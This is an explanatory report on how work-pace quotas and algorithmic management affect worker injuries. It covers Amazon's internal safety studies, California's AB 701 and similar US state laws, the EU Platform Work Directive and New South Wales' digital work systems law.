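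Surveys don't rely on employers' records, but they have other weaknesses. Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto, of the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers for *Pain Points* (2023), and 41% reported an injury at work. The question was not limited to one year, so the result can't be compared with the OSHA rate. The researchers recruited people through social media, and injured workers may have been more willing than others to respond.

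### The Senate investigation

A higher injury rate does not prove that pace is the cause. In June 2023, Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the committee, began investigating why Amazon's rate was so high. His staff interviewed 135 current and former workers over 18 months. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and no emails. The workers had come forward themselves, so their accounts can't show how common each problem was.

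Workers described choosing between following safety rules and meeting the rate, because fetching a ladder or waiting for help with a heavy box takes time. At a target of 350 items an hour, a worker who waits two minutes for help falls nearly 12 items behind. A written safety procedure will therefore do little to protect workers if the rate does not allow time to follow it.

The strongest evidence in the Senate report comes from Amazon's own research. Project Soteria, which began in 2020, was the company's first comprehensive study of what causes its warehouse injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024). During the pandemic, Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed requirements and had given them more time off. The project team found that both policies were associated with a lower risk of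 injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concerns about productivity and on-time delivery.

Amazon's leaders then asked the team to find ways to maximise productivity without increasing injuries. Two years later, the team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace for some jobs, but Amazon rejected the proposal. Another internal group reviewed the team's work and suggested that the injuries reflected workers' "frailty" and "intrinsic likelihood of injury". Amazon told the committee that this group's analysis was the accurate one.

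Amazon's company-wide injury rate fell sharply in 2020 and partly rebounded in 2021, which fits the Soteria team's account of the pandemic policies. But the pandemic also changed staffing, the mix of orders and people's willingness to see a doctor, so the timing alone doesn't show what effect pausing discipline had.

Differences in frailty could explain why one worker gets hurt and another doing the same job does not. They are a weaker explanation for a fall in injuries after a policy change, unless the workforce changed too. A slower pace might also protect the workers who are more easily injured. Amazon could settle much of the disagreement by lowering the required rate at randomly chosen warehouses and comparing injuries per hour worked with those at its other warehouses.

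Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a back injury increased, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. With an hour's break, that is about 216 movements an hour. If each pick involves one such movement, a picker with a target of 350 picks an hour would make 3,150 in a shift, 62% more than the study's estimate.

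The Elderwand team devised a way to keep workers below the limit. Amazon tested how this method would affect customers and decided not to adopt it. The company kept using "microbreaks", short pauses that the committee said had no effect on musculoskeletal disorders. The limit was an estimate for one job and one type of injury, and nobody has tested whether it would have reduced injuries. But the project shows that an employer with detailed tracking data can calculate and enforce a pace limit.

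Amazon rejected the committee's report as an attempt to "support a false narrative" and called its main premise "fundamentally flawed". The committee had only some of the internal documents, so it may have missed context that favoured the company. Amazon could have provided that context by releasing the full studies.

### What California's AB 701 requires

In 2021, California passed AB 701, the first state law on warehouse quotas. It took effect in January 2022 and applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It defines a quota as a required work speed, or a required amount of work in a set time, that workers can be punished for missing.

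| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Employers give each worker a written description of every quota and the possible penalties for missing it | Any maximum pace |
| Breaks and safety | No quota may prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety law | Strains from work that breaks no safety rule |
| Safety time | Employers count time spent complying with safety law as productive time | Working more slowly than the law requires |
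| Access to data | Workers who believe a quota violated their rights can request 90 days of their own speed data | Data on colleagues' speeds |
| Retaliation | The law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain requests or complaints | Employers can try to prove another reason |

The breaks clause covers the walk to the toilet as well as the time spent there, which matters in a warehouse that may cover more than a million square feet. A takt-time average that includes toilet trips may be legal if the target leaves enough time for them. An inspector would need to compare the required number of scans with the working time left after breaks.

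Disclosure helps workers pace a shift and challenge unfair warnings. Workers can slow down after reaching a target of 250 items if they know it, but may keep hurrying if they have to guess. However, an employer can disclose a target of 450 items an hour without lowering it. Because employers can't punish workers for missing a quota that they failed to disclose, they have a strong reason to put the number in writing but a much weaker reason to lower it.

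AB 701's protection against unsafe quotas depends on what other safety laws require. If a rule requires workers to use a ladder, a quota that leaves no time for ladders is illegal. But no California rule sets a maximum number of lifts or reaches per hour. The state's standard on repetitive-motion injuries, in force since 1997, generally applies only after at least two people doing identical work have been diagnosed within a year. An employer could therefore follow AB 701 and still set a pace that causes strains.

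An earlier version of the bill would have required the state to develop a standard for preventing these injuries in warehouses, but its backers dropped that requirement to get the bill passed. The bill still limited quotas that conflict with safety rules, but those limits were much less effective against strain injuries than they would have been with the standard.

### How other states' laws differ

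New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. All of them require employers to disclose quotas, and they restrict punishment of workers who miss quotas that conflict with their breaks. The laws differ more in how they address injuries.

| State | Quota law | Rules on strain injuries in warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2022 | The general repetitive-motion standard, which applies after injuries occur |
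| New York | Passed in 2022 | A separate 2024 law requires a programme to identify and reduce hazards |
| Minnesota | In force since August 2023 | A separate requirement for a written ergonomics programme began in January 2024 |
| Washington | In force since July 2024 | A separate 2023 law lets the state write ergonomics rules for high-risk industries |
| Oregon | Passed in 2024 | None in the quota law |

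New York's 2024 law, the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, requires employers to have someone qualified in ergonomics assess jobs for hazards such as rapid pace, heavy lifting and awkward postures. Employers must then reduce those hazards, either by slowing the work or by other means, such as installing adjustable tables or rotating workers between jobs. The law doesn't set a numerical limit that an inspector can check.

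Minnesota's ergonomics requirement covers large warehouses, meatpacking plants and healthcare facilities. Minnesota's quota law requires the state to open an investigation if a warehouse's or employer's injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. Under California's law, a rate 50% above average only requires officials to decide whether to investigate.

Amazon's national injury rate in 2023 was about 36% above the average for all warehouses. An employer with that rate would cross Minnesota's threshold but not California's. Amazon is so large that its own injuries raise the average, which makes both thresholds harder to reach. Its rate was nearly double that of the rest of the industry, which would exceed both thresholds if the states used that comparison.

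These triggers use injury data without requiring proof that a particular quota caused an injury. They also give employers a reason to record fewer injuries. The states would need to check clinic and workers' compensation records to find out whether a falling injury rate meant fewer people were getting hurt.

The Senate committee recommended a federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act that would combine disclosure of quotas with a national ergonomics standard. OSHA issued a general ergonomics standard in 2000, but Congress repealed it the following year. Without such a standard, federal inspectors generally have to prove that a strain hazard violates an employer's general duty to provide a safe workplace.

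### California's fines and Amazon's appeal

In May 2024, California's labour commissioner issued two citations to Amazon for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. The fines came to $5,901,700, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024). 404 Media reported that the state counted 59,017 violations at $100 each. Of these, 46,697 were at a warehouse in Moreno Valley and 12,320 at one in Redlands.

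The citations covered nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024. They followed an industry-wide operation in which officials contacted more than 1,000 employers and let those breaking the law correct their practices. The labour commissioner said Amazon "declined to engage", according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*.

Amazon argued that it did not need to disclose quotas because it had none, only a system for comparing workers with their peers. The state replied that the law applies if workers have to perform at a specified speed or face discipline. The central question is whether a standard that moves with colleagues' performance counts as a "specified" speed. If it doesn't, an employer could avoid the law by replacing a target of 300 items an hour with a requirement to stay out of the bottom 10%, even though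 that requirement can be stricter.

If a moving standard counts as a quota, the employer still has to describe it in a way workers can use. A notice could state the formula and the rate it produced the previous week. Workers would then know roughly what pace would meet the standard, though the exact figure could change by the end of the shift.

Amazon appealed the citations, and in June 2024 it was waiting for a hearing. No decision appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the case has not yet settled whether peer comparison counts as a quota.

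The fines also show the limits of a disclosure rule. If the two warehouses slowed the work enough to need 300 more full-time employees, those employees would cost about $13.8 million a year at the average base wage of $23 an hour that Amazon reports. The fines of $5.9 million for about six months were large enough to matter in comparison. But Amazon could avoid further fines of this kind by giving workers proper written notice, which would cost very little and would not require a slower pace.

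### Cases about dangerous work

Washington State fined Amazon in 2022 for "willfully" violating safety law and said the company's fast pace of work increased the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, according to WhatJobs' *Amazon Fined $5.9 Million After 59,000 Labor Violations*. Amazon challenged the findings, and in 2024 a judge at the state's appeals board rejected the claim that the pace was hazardous. The case shows that it can be hard to prove a work rate is dangerous when no rule defines a safe one.

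Federal inspectors opened cases at several Amazon warehouses in 2022 after referrals from prosecutors in New York, according to Insurance Journal (2023). They cited the company for exposing workers to injury risks and for failing to record some injuries. In December 2024, Amazon settled the federal ergonomics cases by paying $145,000 and agreeing to assess and reduce ergonomic hazards across its US operations. The announced terms did not set a maximum work rate.

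Federal penalties give a company of Amazon's size little financial reason to slow the pace of work. The Senate committee counted more than 50 alleged violations in two years, with proposed penalties totaling less than $300,000. OSHA inspections also dropped by 20% over six months of 2025 compared with the same period in 2024, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (2026).

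In the newest case, a coalition of labour and community groups asked New York State in October 2026 to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). In early November the state's labour department opened an investigation at JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers.

Workers there say Amazon has sidestepped one of New York's two laws and ignored the other, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. The foundation supports the union's campaign, and the investigation has not yet established whether the workers are right. One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, repeatedly took items from a metal shelf until he woke up one day in 2024 unable to open his hand. He had trigger finger, a tendon condition that kept him out of work for nearly a year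 and a half. New York's 2024 law is meant to prevent this type of injury, and the investigation could show whether the state can enforce that law against a large employer.

### Have the laws reduced injuries?

No published study appears to compare injury rates before and after these laws, or between states with and without them. Amazon's national injury rate fell 14% between 2021 and 2023, after California's law took effect, but most of its warehouses were in states without such a law. Injuries were also falling elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third consecutive annual decline. A lower rate in California would therefore be little evidence, by itself, that the law reduced injuries.

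Researchers could run a better test with public data. OSHA publishes injuries and hours worked for individual warehouses, so they could compare Amazon's sites in California with its sites in states without such laws. The laws began on different dates, which would help separate their effects from those of national changes in Amazon's technology or policies.

A single warehouse records too few injuries to show whether a quota law reduces them. A site with 2,000 full-time workers and Amazon's 2023 injury rate would record about 131 injuries a year, and chance alone could make the next year's number about 25% higher or lower. Across 20 such warehouses, chance could change the total by only about 5%, so researchers could detect a 10% fall if nothing else differed between the states.

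Researchers would need data from several earlier years because 2019 and 2020 were both unusual for Amazon. Amazon might also have changed its practices nationwide in response to California's law, in which case the other states would have improved too and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

Strain injuries are harder to track because the annual totals don't separate them from falls and other accidents. Detailed public records of individual cases begin only with 2023, after California's law had taken effect, but they could help evaluate New York's 2024 law, Washington's quota law and the California fines.

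Most importantly, the public data don't include the pace of work, so they can't show whether employers slowed it. Workers have a right to request their own speed data, so a union or university could collect these records from volunteers and check whether required rates changed after the state issued its fines, although volunteers might not be typical of the workforce.

New York is the best place to separate the effects of disclosure from those of hazard reduction, because its quota law, which requires disclosure, took effect in June 2023 and its newer law, which requires employers to reduce hazards, took effect in June 2025. If disclosure alone prevents injuries, New York warehouses should have improved relative to those in other states after the first law. If strains become less common only when employers also reduce hazards, most of the improvement should come after the second law, and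 only at warehouses that follow it.

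## Safety duties that cover automated management in any job

Software now schedules, monitors or scores work in many jobs besides delivery and warehousing. The European Union and the Australian state of New South Wales have responded with laws on the safety of that software. These laws can cover an unsafe target even in a job that has no specific speed limit, but someone has to show that the target is unsafe. Only four of the EU's 27 countries wrote its directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline, and there is no evidence yet that either law has prevented injuries.

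### How far the software has spread

In its survey of managers in six countries, the OECD asked about 15 uses of algorithmic management, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocating schedules and tasks, giving instructions |
| Monitoring | Tracking work speed, location, and fatigue or alertness |
| Evaluation | Setting targets, rewarding or penalising performance, ranking workers on a leaderboard |

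The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports that evaluation tools were very common only in the United States. In Europe, 79% of firms have some kind of algorithmic management tool, so probably far fewer use software to set targets. Scheduling software can set a pace without an explicit target by assigning more work than fits into a shift.

A Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies, published in October 2026, gives lower figures. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 42% of the companies said they used AI or algorithmic management. Of those, 36% used it to monitor performance and productivity (about 15% of all companies surveyed), and 30% used it for logistics, planning and staff scheduling (about 13%). The most common use was customer service, which may not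 affect anyone's pace of work, and most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

Both surveys count managers or companies, so they can't show how many workers have their pace set by software.

### Health and injuries in newly affected jobs

The clearest health findings concern stress. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, in which algorithmic performance monitoring was associated with greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Exhausted people make more mistakes, so their exhaustion could lead to injuries. But employers may choose to monitor jobs that were already demanding, in which case the software would not cause all of the strain.

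Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that app-based management has reached cleaning, health care and social care. They also describe Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where platform drivers said they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A longer time allowance would not remove this danger, because it comes from rides that drivers feel unable to refuse.

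In home care, the pressure is more like a courier's deadline. Suppose software schedules six half-hour visits in 200 minutes, leaving 20 minutes for the five journeys between them. If each journey takes ten minutes, the carer is 30 minutes short and can drive faster or cut each visit to 25 minutes. Lifting a client by hand instead of setting up a hoist might save those five minutes, but it could injure the carer's back or cause the client to fall. Amazon workers described the same choice when deciding whether to fetch a ladder.

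No published study appears to compare injury rates between carers or cleaners whose work is set by software and those who do the same job without it. Such a comparison would need to account for the clients or rooms each group gets, because an employer may use software mainly at its busiest sites.

### What the EU directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) covers companies that use automated systems to organise work requested by customers through an app or website. As with any EU directive, each member country has to write it into its own legislation. It generally does not cover a hotel or factory that manages its own staff with similar software.

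| Duty | What the platform must do | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (Article 12) | Evaluate the risks of accidents, strain and psychological harm from its automated systems, and take preventive measures | People with an employment relationship |
| Information (Article 9) | Disclose the main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance | Employees and the self-employed |
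| Human oversight (Article 10) | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with staff who can override them | Employees and the self-employed |
| Explanation and review (Article 11) | Explain decisions, and answer a request for review within two weeks | Employees and most self-employed people |

Article 12 also forbids platforms from using automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their safety or health. This could apply to a delivery deadline, a bonus that expires at midnight or a rating that falls whenever a worker refuses a job. The directive does not define undue pressure, so national authorities and courts will have to decide what counts.

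The safety article protects only people who have an employment relationship, or whom the authorities treat as having one. Many couriers work as self-employed contractors and would first have to challenge that status. The directive makes this easier by presuming employment if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers are wrongly classified as contractors, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Under the directive, someone who really is self-employed can demand an explanation of a deadline but can't rely on the ban on undue pressure.

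Human oversight still allows a platform's software to set targets, such as a 12-minute deadline, without a person approving each one. But a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, which could reduce the fear of deactivation that makes some couriers hurry. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platform later cleared nearly half of those workers. A human reviewer might have caught some of these errors, but a reviewer who makes no errors could still be enforcing an unsafe target.

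The right to an explanation has a similar limit, because a reply that takes two weeks comes far too late for a courier with 12 minutes to make a delivery. Explanations are more useful for showing a pattern, for example if 50 couriers ask why their lateness scores fell and all get the same answer about a road closure the software missed. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert to examine planned changes to a system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert.

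The penalties may give platforms more reason to protect data than to reduce pressure on workers. For breaches of Articles 7 to 11, which cover data and algorithms, the directive applies the upper limit on fines from EU privacy law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sets no such figure for Article 12, which covers safety, so each country decides the penalty for an unsafe system, which must be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate". Fines over automated decisions can be large. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

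### Which countries met the deadline

Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*) and Stawiska (2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*) report that only four countries implemented the directive on time.

| Position in early December 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Implemented | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia |
| Some parts implemented | Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden |
| Existing laws that give platform workers employment status | Cyprus and Malta |
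| No published draft | Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark |

About half of the countries without a law were debating one on 1 December, and France's labour minister had already said France would be late.

A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so until Germany passes a law to implement this one, a courier there can't use Article 12 against a platform in court. Existing German safety law still applies to employees. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for missing the deadline to implement a directive on whistleblowers.

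National laws that implement the directive may also leave gaps where platforms use subcontractors, as they often do in German food delivery. The directive requires countries to give workers the same protection when their contract is with an intermediary. But a subcontractor that formally employs a courier may have no access to the software that sets the deadlines, so the national law needs to make the platform answerable too. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, to make platforms employ their workers directly.

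### Proposals to cover all employees in the EU

A 1989 framework directive requires employers in the EU to assess risks to their employees. It applies to targets set by software as much as to dangerous machines, but it contains no specific duties on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that newer laws don't fill this gap. The EU's AI Act treats some employment software as high-risk but does not cover every algorithmic tool. The EU's privacy law restricts how employers use personal data, but an employer can comply fully and still use an accurate record of a cleaner's speed to set an unsafe number of rooms.

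The European Parliament adopted recommendations on algorithmic management in all workplaces on 17 December 2025, and the Commission replied in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). The Commission is now preparing a Quality Jobs Act. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas for possible action. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several measures.

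Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped to adopt the proposal, including a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. It was still unpublished on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to EFBWW, a federation of building workers' unions. European unions want binding law, and the European Trade Union Confederation argued in a statement carried by industriAll Europe that the non-binding measures among the Commission's options would not bring the change workers need.

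The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and countries had until December 2026 to implement it. If a directive for all employees also took five years from proposal to implementation, it would reach workplaces around the end of 2031, and later in countries that missed the deadline.

### The New South Wales law

New South Wales has already extended its law to ordinary workplaces. Both houses of its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill on 12 February 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*. It is the first Australian law specifically on the safety of digital work systems, and it defines such a system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform".

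A new section, 21A, requires businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that work allocated by a digital system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Mondaq's *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems* lists the risks a business has to consider, and the NSW Government also lists discriminatory allocation of work. The examples in the table are illustrative.

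| Risk in the law | Example |
|---|---|
| Excessive or unreasonable workloads | A schedule with no travel time between home-care visits |
| Excessive or unreasonable performance metrics | A lateness score that counts delays at a broken lift |
| Excessive or unreasonable monitoring | An alert to the manager whenever a worker pauses |
| Discriminatory allocation of work | Heavier jobs for workers from one cultural background |

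The law sets no numerical limit for any of these risks. A demanding target isn't automatically excessive. But a target that most workers meet may still be excessive, since those who got hurt may have left.

The state's safety law counts contractors as workers, so it can protect a self-employed courier whom Article 12 of the EU directive would not cover. Sydney couriers described stacked orders and short bonus periods to Song and Fielbaum, and both are ways of allocating work by software. Section 21A fits less well when a tool only measures pace and a supervisor hands out the work. That tool would probably fall under the business's general duty of care, which the amendment also expands.

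A business remains responsible even when another company's algorithm allocates the work, according to Holding Redlich, an Australian law firm. For example, a small parcel contractor may have no power to change the routes it receives from a large retailer's software, but it could still be liable for sending a driver out on an impossible one. The duty will therefore work best if regulators also pursue the company that controls the software.

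Government inspectors can examine these systems, and so can entry permit holders, who are usually union officials. The amendment expands permit holders' rights when they enter a workplace to investigate a suspected breach of safety law (Greenwood, *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, 2026). This could matter a great deal for targets, because the evidence is often in the software and not visible on the workplace floor. PwC's *When technology becomes a WHS Risk* (2026) calls the wider right of entry controversial.

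The law takes effect in phases. According to Holding Redlich, regulators gained the power to issue guidelines and conduct reviews when the bill received assent on 18 February 2026. The main duties begin on a date the government sets by proclamation, and it had not announced one when parliament passed the bill. These duties can start before the guidelines are ready, which would leave businesses to judge for themselves what "excessive" means.

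### How a general duty differs from a number

Suppose a hotel's software assigns a cleaner 14 rooms in a seven-hour shift, or 30 minutes each. Cleaning a room takes 20 minutes if the guest is staying another night and 40 if the guest has checked out.

| Rooms in the shift | Work at a safe pace | Extra speed needed to finish in 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 stays and 7 checkouts | 7 hours | None |
| 3 stays and 11 checkouts | 8 hours 20 minutes | 19% |

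A legal limit of 14 rooms would allow both shifts. A general safety duty could cover the unsafe shift, because it requires the hotel to consider the actual workload. Regulators could set a better limit, such as one that counts each checkout room as two stayover rooms, but they would have to write a separate limit for every job, as with job-pace limits in meat plants.

An inspector enforcing a numerical limit only has to count the rooms, but one enforcing a general duty also has to show that the workload was excessive. The hotel can reply that its estimate of 40 minutes was wrong, that the cleaner was slow or that other cleaners managed. In 2024, a Washington State judge sided with Amazon in this kind of argument.

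Injury records often can't show whether a tighter schedule has made work more dangerous. An employer with 200 carers and an annual injury rate of 5 per 100 would expect 10 injuries a year, but chance alone could produce from about 4 to 16. If a tighter schedule raised the expected number by half, to 15, the actual count could still fall within that range. An inspector would have a stronger case with measurements of the work itself, such as the hand-force scores used in the slaughterhouse studies, or records of how often carers skipped the hoist when they were running late.

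The duty to assess risks is much easier to enforce. An inspector can ask a platform for its assessment of how its deadlines affect crashes, and a missing or obviously inadequate assessment is a breach even if nobody has been hurt. But a firm can write a careful assessment and still keep the target. Regulators can reduce this problem by checking whether the assessment contains data on injuries at different paces of work, and what the firm changed as a result.

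A general duty also changes the financial calculation for a platform that bears only part of the cost of injuries. Suppose a looser deadline would cost the platform 8 cents an order and prevent injuries that cost 10 cents an order, of which the platform pays 2. Without the duty, the platform would keep the tight deadline. Under Australian safety law, cost excuses a business from acting only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The platform should therefore loosen the deadline, and probably should even if doing so cost 12 cents. The law requires a business to consider the whole risk to workers, including harm it doesn't pay for, although it does not put a monetary value on injuries.

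### Employers' objections

Employers can object that nobody knows in advance what "undue pressure" or an "excessive" metric means. The New South Wales definition is wide enough to include a simple rostering program, so a shop with ten staff may have to consider software it has used for years without trouble. But safety law has long required a safe system of work without specifying one for every workplace, and the effort required depends on the risk. If everyone comfortably finishes the work they are rostered to do, the roster should need little assessment. The objection is stronger when penalties apply before regulators have published any guidance. Regulators could answer much of it by publishing a few worked examples or a pace they presume to be safe.

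Trade secrets are a second worry, especially where a union official may inspect the software, because a competitor could benefit from knowing how a platform assigns orders. But an inspector checking a target rarely needs the source code. The time allowed for each job, the time it took and the injuries that followed are usually more informative. The EU directive requires platforms to disclose the main factors in a decision and how much each one matters. It also lets courts order a platform to produce confidential evidence while protecting that evidence from wider release. Without such a power, a worker might have to prove that a target was unsafe while the employer held all the data.

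Assessments, consultation and slower targets also cost money. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers about new technology improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. The result is encouraging, but three firms are too few to show what would happen across an economy, and consultation is cheaper than hiring more people. Making an unsafe target safe may well reduce output. The employer would then bear a cost to prevent injuries that workers, insurers and public health services would otherwise pay for.

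Some employers may also question the need for a new duty, since the existing one already covers unsafe work. The NSW Government describes its reform as clarifying and adding to existing duties. Its safety minister, Sophie Cotsis, said managers are responsible for the human impact when they delegate tasks to a harmful algorithm, according to OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*. If the law only restates existing duties, most of its practical value will come from the new rights to inspect software.

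### Evidence of effect

Both laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on injuries. South Korea's ban on dangerously tight delivery times, one of the older rules most like them, has no published evaluation either.

Europe's missed deadline could let researchers compare couriers in Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia with those in countries that act later, before and after each law takes effect. The directive will supply part of the data, because it requires platforms to tell authorities how many people work through them and, on request, the average weekly hours of those who work regularly. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the hours worked, which injury counts for couriers have mostly lacked.

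The directive does not require platforms to report injuries, so countries would have to collect that data separately, as Singapore does. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029, with particular attention to intermediaries and the presumption of employment. Unless countries start recording injuries and delivery times soon, the Commission will have little evidence on safety for that review.
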